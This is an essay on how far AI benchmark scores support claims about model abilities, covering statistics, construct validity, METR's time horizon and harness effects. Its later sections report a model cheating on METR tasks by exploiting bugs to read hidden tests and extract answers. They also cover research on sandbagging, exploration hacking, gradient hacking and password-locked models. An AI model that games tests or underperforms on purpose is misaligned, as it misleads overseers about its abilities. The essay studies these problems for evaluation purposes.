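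Most real cases will lie between the two. Survey statisticians, who meet the same problem when they interview several people in one household, use an approximate formula for the number of independent results that a clustered sample is worth:

n′ = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). The next table also includes a case in which 30% of the tasks are broken, so no model could have passed them. OpenAI estimated that roughly this share of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

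| The forty tasks | Independent results | 95% upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sound, all independent | 40 | 7% |
| 12 broken, the other 28 independent | 28 | 10% |
| Eight templates, ρ = 0.5 | about 13 | 20% |
| Eight templates, identical results within each | 8 | 31% |

The developer cannot estimate ρ from the forty failures, because the results are identical both within and across templates. The record would look like this whether ρ was 0 or 1, so independence is a presupposition of this test in the sense defined earlier. The developer can get evidence about ρ from other models that complete some of the tasks. If those models tend to pass either all five tasks from a template or none, ρ is high for them and probably high for the new model too.

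Running each task ten times does not help much either. It gives a better estimate of how the model does on these forty tasks, but does not reduce the uncertainty from having sampled only forty.

Even the 7% bound applies only to the population that the tasks represent. If the developer picked unusually hard tasks, it bounds the success rate only for tasks that hard, though the calculation is the same as for a representative sample.

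### Rival descriptions of the same score

More questions shrink the bound, but they don't show how to describe the population. Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1955 with what he called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

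Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial merely because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before then. Someone who had grown up with these two words would need to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI evaluation, where the rival descriptions are far less strange. Suppose a model does well on a benchmark of legal questions, each of which supplies the relevant text. Its success fits three descriptions equally well: "it is good at legal reasoning", "it is good at answering legal questions when the text is supplied", and "it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three predict the same results on the benchmark, but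 not when a client asks about the current law without supplying any text. More questions of the same kind will not show which description is right, as long as all three predict the same results on them.

The forty failures also have more than one possible explanation. The model may be unable to break into protected networks, or it may just be unable to do so from the starting points these tasks provide. If there were 400 failures on tasks of the same design, the upper bound on the success rate would fall below 1%, but both explanations would still fit.

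Goodman's own answer was that people are right to prefer "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions. This helps less with language models, because the record of successful predictions using "legal reasoning" is about people. A lawyer who can analyse a statute when given it can normally also find it, but nobody has comparable experience of whether a new model with one of these abilities also has the other.

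Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the MuSR questions they were using and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, including the one without duplicates in the training data, but did not rise on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery puzzles. The half without duplicates was a random selection from the same source, so its higher score was a fair estimate of how the model would do on further MuSR questions. That score is consistent with the model having become better at reasoning about stories, or only at MuSR questions. The TrueDetective result favours the second description, but only weakly, because Olmo 3 was scoring 28% on those puzzles, where random guessing gets about 24%. A model scoring that low might have improved at reasoning and still been unable to solve them.

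Reynolds asks evaluators to state exactly which step they are taking beyond the tested cases and to look for evidence about that step, though he does not claim to solve the riddle. The most direct evidence comes from sampling the cases that people care about. Companies had advertised their legal research tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them. When researchers queried the tools, more than 17% of the answers contained such material. An evaluator can also vary one suspect feature at a time, for instance by giving the model the same legal questions without the text. Each test of this kind can rule out a particular rival, but somebody has to think of the rival first, and other rivals will always fit the results so far. Deciding which rivals deserve a test requires a judgement about what the ability consists of, which evaluators cannot get from the scores.

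## Assuming the score measures an ability

Nobody can observe an ability such as legal reasoning directly, so evaluators infer it from scores. To do this, they need to know how scores depend on the ability, but it seems they could learn that only if they could already measure the ability. Physicists had the same problem with temperature and took more than two centuries to solve it.

### The thermometer problem

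A simple way to make a thermometer is to put mercury in a glass tube, mark its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. This assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To test this, someone would have to plot the volume of mercury against the temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). Someone who wants to know X but can observe only Y needs a law, X = f(Y), to infer X from Y. To test the law, they would have to know both X and Y, but the law is their only way of finding X.

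Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100, because their makers marked those points on each one, but disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly, and agreement at 0 and 100 doesn't show which one, if any.

In Chang's account, physicists got out of the circle by successive correction. People started with touch, which ranks things as hotter or colder. The earliest instruments were tubes of fluid with no scale, and people trusted them because the fluid generally moved when things felt hotter. But touch can contradict itself, since lukewarm water feels cold to a hand just out of hot water and warm to one just out of cold. The fluid stands at a single level in that water, so people believed the instrument and used it to correct touch, even though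 touch had been their reason to trust it.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without assuming how any fluid expands. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures temperature, any two of that type should agree at every temperature, even if their makers used different glass or a different quantity of fluid. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings at high temperatures differed by several degrees, depending on the glass. Air thermometers containing air of different densities agreed closely. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a standard, but he could not show that air expands evenly, since every air thermometer might have been wrong in the same way.

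William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule used existing thermometers to estimate how far real air departs from the theoretical ideal, and corrected the thermometers accordingly. Because the corrections were small, errors in the original thermometers made little difference.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Physicists judged their progress without ever comparing a thermometer with the true temperature, using signs such as samples of the same substance melting at nearly the same reading, or the laws of gases taking a simpler form.

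### Networks of predicted relations

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the history of the thermometer to defend mental testing in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the results agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but later trusted the tests over the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if a child had a very high score and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would no longer conclude that the test had failed.

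A construct is an unobserved property, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, that people take a score to measure. No single observation defines a construct, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed that it gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations that link it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. For example, psychologists expect reasoning ability to correlate with working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but not with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test has construct validity to the extent that its scores show the predicted pattern.

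In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that anyone who claims to measure a language model's reasoning needs a nomological network. Borsboom's causal view of validity requires reasoning to exist inside the model and cause its scores. Research on models' internal workings gives this little support so far, because it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Kane's approach avoids that requirement but gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning consists of.

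Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down the network before they build any test. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities that breaks reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted average, and check whether the average correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. Benchmark designers have often built the tests first. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the well-known benchmarks of "general" vision and language ability were collections of whatever tasks their designers could easily obtain, with no theory of the ability behind them.

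Results may not match the network. For example, some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to what the theory of human abilities predicts. The benchmarks may be bad, the theory may be wrong about language models, or both may be true. Freiesleben recognises this as Duhem's problem and recommends doubting the benchmarks first, since few designers have tested theirs carefully.

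This is sensible advice for a new benchmark, but a researcher who keeps revising benchmarks until the results fit a theory of human abilities will end up with the human pattern whether or not models have it. If the network gives "reasoning" its meaning, a researcher who revises the network instead is now measuring something else under the same name. Predictions that nobody used in building the tests would help, as the constant melting points did, because researchers could not have arranged for them to come true.

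### Do benchmarks for the same ability agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, carried out something close to Regnault's test. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety properties such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models hardly differed from the mid-ranked ones and four because the answer format had distorted the rankings.

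If the benchmarks measure what their designers intended, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly (convergence), and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should rank them less similarly (discrimination). The capability benchmarks converged, but except for summarisation they did not discriminate, since the rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often as similar as the rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks did not converge. For bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative.

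The capability result could arise because the benchmarks fail to separate reasoning from knowledge, or because they separate them well enough but the two abilities rise together from one model to the next, as height and vocabulary do in growing children. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general ability. A researcher could remove it by comparing models that are equally good overall, or could train a model in one ability and see whether its scores for the other also change.

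The format of a benchmark affected its results, just as the construction of Regnault's mercury thermometers affected their readings. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that a program checks against a key, and free answers that another language model judges. Sharing a format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped benchmarks only by whether a model judged the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

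They also found individual benchmarks that seem to have the wrong label. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A better score may therefore reflect better reasoning and no change in bias, yet developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model.

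Safety benchmarks could agree weakly even if each is well made, because "bias" may cover several properties that have little to do with each other, and each benchmark could be a good measure of one of them. Desai and colleagues could not tell whether this was the case, because designers had often described the property too vaguely. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found the same vagueness on a larger scale in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure properties whose definition researchers dispute. Some also required unrelated skills, such as following a complicated answer format, which can make a model fail a puzzle it has solved. Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

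AI evaluation is therefore at a stage like the early history of the thermometer. Evaluators have rough judgements about which tasks require reasoning, instruments whose results partly match them, and, since Desai and colleagues, a check on whether instruments of one kind agree. They lack a theory of the ability that could show how far off each instrument is, as Thomson's definition could for thermometers. They are also short of fixed points like the boiling point of water, which doesn't change with use, because a benchmark becomes easier once its questions are in training data.

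### One set of answers, several abilities

Without such a theory, an evaluator has to choose how to infer an ability from answers. To test how much the choice matters, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories of capability.

Classical test theory treats each result as a true score plus random error, so a model's capability is its average accuracy. Nearly all published benchmarks use this theory, usually implicitly. Item response theory also accounts for each question's difficulty. A cognitive diagnostic model specifies which of several separate skills each question requires. A Bayesian network adds links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

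Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but gave different estimates of how good the models were. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at finding words that belong to a category, but item response theory gave it a higher ability on the word task because its questions were harder.

The scores differed more sharply between the two theories that list skills, although both analyses used the same answers. Most of the AI models did badly at recommending films. The diagnostic model linked this task to only one skill, social reasoning, so their scores for that skill were low. The Bayesian network also linked the task to knowledge of the world and attributed many of the failures to that, so their scores for social reasoning were markedly higher.

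Jo and Wilson chose the list of skills as a demonstration, and the models were far from the best available, so the size of the disagreement means little in itself. But the disagreement shows how a statement like "this model is weak at social reasoning" can depend on whether somebody thought of a rival explanation. An evaluator could test the rival explanation here by asking the models factual questions about films.

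### What item response theory assumes

Some of the assumptions in item response theory's formula, σ(a(θ − b)), are conventions. Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the ability scale is as arbitrary as that of the Celsius scale. Three other assumptions are claims about the world.

One assumption is that a single ability accounts for the results. Desai and colleagues tested this for pairs of benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the results and fitted the rest twice, once with a shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden results, measured by the chance that a version gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved this by only 0.011 for reasoning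 and knowledge, but by 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, the largest difference for any pair of concepts.

Even the larger figure does not establish that there are two traits, because item response theory assumes that more of a trait means higher scores. A cautious model refuses most harmful requests but also refuses many harmless ones, so a single trait, caution, would also make the shared version predict poorly unless someone first reversed one set of scores.

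The theory also assumes that questions are independent once ability is given:

P(both right | θ) = P(first right | θ) × P(second right | θ)

Suppose a group of models has equal ability, and 60% of them answer one question correctly and 60% answer another correctly. If the questions are independent, about 36% of the models will get both right. If 55% do, the questions have something else in common, perhaps a template or a second ability that the theory doesn't include.

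Jo and Wilson argue that benchmarks routinely violate this assumption. The same few people write all the questions, usually in one wording each, and language models are sensitive to wording in systematic ways. Evaluators can average results over several wordings, but they then have to assume that wording effects cancel out over the wordings people would naturally use, and nobody has a random sample of those.

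Finally, a question must be equally difficult for any two test-takers of equal ability, or their scores will not mean the same thing. Psychologists check this by matching people from two groups on total score and comparing their results on each question. An evaluator could do the same with models from two developers. If one developer's models do much better on certain questions than expected from their total scores, those questions may have been in the training data.

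This check has a blind spot. Suppose every question is easier by an amount c for one developer's models, for a reason that has nothing to do with ability. Then

σ(a(θ − (b − c))) = σ(a((θ + c) − b))

The left side describes models for which the questions are easier, and the right side describes models whose ability is higher by c. The probabilities are identical, so no analysis of these answers could distinguish the two cases. The check finds only questions that are out of line with the rest. To detect an advantage on every question, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as results on newly written questions.

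### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a well-known attempt to put AI ability on an easily understood scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. It is not the time a model can work unattended, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

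The suite that METR used until November 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

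p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the odds of success are two hours divided by t. They are 4 to 1 for a half-hour task and 1 to 4 for an eight-hour task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the resulting horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

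The curve has the same form as an item response theory model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, whereas item response theory would estimate it from the models' results. Human time therefore has the role that mercury had in the thermometer, and METR assumes that it rises evenly with difficulty for models.

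Researchers can test this assumption because they can also estimate difficulty from the models' results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates it this way for the 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for models rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

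The time a task takes people also leaves much of its difficulty for a model unexplained. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third.

*how to game the metr plot*, a forum critique, goes further. *how to game the metr plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and it suggests that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. The mathematics partly supports this. If β is the same for every model, the best-fitting h is the one for which

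Σ w p = Σ w S

where S is the model's success rate on each task and w is the task's weight. The right side is just weighted accuracy, and the left side rises with h, so the horizon is accuracy converted into hours. METR's published method lets β vary between models, which makes the relation inexact. But in METR's own comparison, the version with a common β was the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. The human times then contribute only the conversion, and its value depends on whether Fithian's kind of check comes out well.

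### How far the analysis moves the number

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so few results showed where their success rate falls to 50%, and the estimates came to depend on details of the analysis. For example, until 3 March 2026 METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves. For a strong model, a flatter curve fitted to the same successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

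METR then tried other defensible changes. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, show how much these matter.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| As if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

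In the second row, a better record produces a lower horizon, which should not happen with a sensible measure of ability. The curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the curve has to flatten to fit those failures, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and the horizon is lower. This happens to METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

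The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks will rank among the longest because METR overestimated their length, which raises the horizons of the best models. Few people have attempted the longest tasks, and when METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

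All of these figures fall within the interval METR had published for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. In January, one of the original study's main authors had warned in a note by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

The trend in time horizons is more secure than the individual values. If METR's human times were all twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, if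 METR's better professionals attempted the harder tasks, the human times would be increasingly too short as tasks got harder, and that would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR had not released the necessary data.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some attempts it exploited a bug to learn about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates from the same runs:

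- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the horizon is more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It had already warned that its suite is unreliable above 16 hours.

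These numbers differ partly because they reflect different choices about what to measure, and neither choice rests on a factual mistake. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a job within the rules has reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about attacks on computer systems may be interested in the skill that the cheating shows.

But if the question is what the model could have achieved honestly, there is a true answer, which METR did not observe. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting every one as a success assumes it could. The results, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, are roughly the bounds that Manski's method would give. Discarding the attempts treats them as missing at random, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR could narrow the range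 by closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks. It also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and further runs could test this.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Because the horizon estimate was inconclusive, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

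### What people choose and what they can find out

Several features of the time horizon are conventions. METR chose software tasks, compared models with people who are new to a project, and set the success threshold at 50%. Raising the threshold to 80% cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over one. Someone who needs reliable work may find the 80% threshold more useful, but neither is the true one. What "reasoning" should include is also a convention.

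Once people have fixed these choices, whether the score predicts anything else is an empirical question. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes, and METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

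But Witkin's conclusion is too strong. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though at different levels. So a rising software horizon is some evidence that models are improving in other fields, but an eight-hour software horizon gives little idea of how long a task they can manage in those fields.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newer evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none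 of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results count against treating the horizon as a measure of general research ability. It could still be a good measure of ability at tasks whose success a program can check, which are also the tasks to which developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning.

Records of real work offer a more direct test. In a November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts that extend METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that the research tasks models complete inside these companies are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

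This is the right kind of evidence, but employees decide which tasks to hand over, and they may hand over harder ones as models improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length could then stay flat even as the models' ability rose. To rule this out, a company could give successive models the same sample of past assignments, chosen without regard to what anyone thought a model could do. The results should be judged by people who do not know which model did the work.

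## Assuming that failure shows a missing ability

A score can measure the right ability and still be too low. An evaluator who reports that a model failed has observed certain attempts, but readers usually want to know how the model would do in attempts that nobody has made.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers get from one to the other. The developer lists ways a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for them, and tries to get the model to do those tasks. If nobody can, the developer assumes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. Written out, the inference has four premises:

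1. Evaluators tried certain methods in a certain harness, and the model failed.
2. The methods were strong enough to bring the ability out of a model that had it, was trying and had a suitable harness.
3. The harness gave the model the tools and memory it needed.
4. The model was trying.

The conclusion is that the model lacks the ability. Only the first premise comes from the test record, and if any of the others is false, a capable model may fail.

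Whether a model lacks an ability also depends on whose resources the claim assumes. Suppose a model fails with every prompt but succeeds after a day of further training. People with their own copy of the model can do that training and use the ability, but people who can only send it prompts can't.

### Methods that are too weak

A model may fail to show an ability even when nobody has hidden it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an example found during a search for deliberate underperformance. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary small model, on a single worked answer from a set of reasoning problems raised its accuracy on some of those problems by 10 percentage points. Training it on one programming answer instead produced the same gain. One programming answer can hardly teach a model to solve reasoning puzzles, so the training probably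 changed how the model used abilities it already had. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers kept the version that scored best on the test, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because somebody may always find a better method. It adds that failure is not on its own strong evidence that the ability is missing. That is right if "on its own" means without evidence about the methods. The calculation for the forty tasks showed that the same failures can be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how likely the methods were to work. Evaluators can investigate that likelihood.

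### A harness that holds the model back

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a change of harness. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Project Naptime later put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

ARC-AGI-3, a more recent case, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A model loses marks if it solves a game in more actions than people need. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

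When OpenAI staff examined the attempts, they found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

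OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and both settings are features of a service it sells. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since made a similar comparison using games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the model's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long records.

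| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points.

Whether the two scores measure the same thing depends on what someone wants to know. Both are relevant to whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but the lower one is a poor measurement of this, because the same model nearly reached the maximum once it could keep its own reasoning. Anyone who concluded from the Standard score alone that many of the games were beyond Astra would have been wrong.

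ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when each must decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed on those terms. Keeping good notes is also an ability, so the 62.7% score measures skill at the games and at note-keeping combined. The Adapter score is the wrong one for comparing models this way, because the Adapter does much of the remembering for the model.

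Results from more models would show how different skill at the games is from note-keeping. If both harnesses ranked models in the same order, the Standard harness would mostly be measuring skill at the games under a handicap. If some models' scores fell far more than others' without the Adapter, note-keeping would be a substantial separate ability. Astra's results can't settle this because its Adapter scores are all too close to 100% to differ much. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of score from now on.

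It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, admits that the site had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the harness contained the solutions, any model could score 100%. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such help. That difference matters when comparing Astra with people, but less when judging whether someone could misuse Astra, since a criminal could give it the same tools.

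### When training can rule out holding back

A better harness may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) asks what evaluators have to assume in that case. He distinguishes capability evaluations from alignment (propensity) evaluations, which test when a model would try to do something, such as prevent people from shutting it down.

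Evaluators who test a model without training it on the task have to assume that it is not gaming the test, because a model that recognises a test can give any answer, and nothing in the procedure penalises a wrong one. Hubinger adds that evaluators need a reason for this assumption that does not come from other tests of the same kind.

Evaluators can first train the model on the task they are testing, which should remove any deliberate underperformance. How reliably this works depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that earns a reward, so if a model avoids ever succeeding, there is nothing to strengthen. This avoidance is called exploration hacking, and evaluators have to assume that it is not happening.

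Evaluators can avoid that assumption by training the model on ready-made examples of success, drawn from the same source as the test questions, so that the training doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. The model could then hide its ability only by thinking in ways that stop the training from changing it as intended, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such tests until models are far beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can edit themselves or store commitments in a database.

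The same reasoning does not help with alignment. Training a model to do something can show evaluators whether it is able to do it, but not whether it would have done it by default. Without the training, they must again assume that the model is not gaming the test. Hubinger therefore thinks a trustworthy test of alignment will have to draw on an understanding of how the model works internally. He leaves open what such a test would have to assume.

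Training on examples may also teach a model something it could not do before. Success after training would then overstate the model's original ability. But this makes failure stronger evidence that the ability was missing, because a model that had the ability before training should be even less likely to fail afterward.

Experiments support Hubinger's ordering of the two kinds of training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform. They found that these models could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out the ability, but that training on examples quickly recovered it.

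Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can write examples for known security flaws, but not for a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered. Hubinger's partial answer is to start with weak examples and use reinforcement learning to improve from there. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a similar combination on models trained to sandbag in mathematics, science and programming. Examples and reinforcement learning together reliably recovered the models' abilities, even though the supervision was too weak to verify the answers fully.

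This makes the lack of perfect examples less serious, at least for tasks like those in the study. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that these were short and took a single step. The method also works only as long as the model cannot tell training from real use.

### Finding abilities that researchers have hidden

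To test whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. Many studies use password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Running such a model with the password shows how much ability the lock hides.

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two locked on some tests and three honest. The other team, of three or four people, had to identify the locked ones. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. It then had a further 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and ended with two of the five correct.

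After the first stage, the second team was confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was locked. The team put the probability that each honest model was sandbagging above 90%, although it may have exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers. The first team had made one of the honest models, a small one, look larger, so the second team expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

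Training was much better at recovering ability than at showing which models had hidden it. Training on one correct worked example from the relevant test restored the hidden ability of both locked models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers established that result only afterwards. But training also improved some honest models, so a large gain did not prove sandbagging. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much ability a model had hidden. On one test, the password raised a locked model's score by 13 percentage points, while training raised it by about 35.

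This confusion does little harm to a claim about capability. If a single example is enough to produce a dangerous skill, the developer has to plan for that skill whether or not the model was hiding it. The confusion matters more if the developer wants to know whether the model has been deceiving people.

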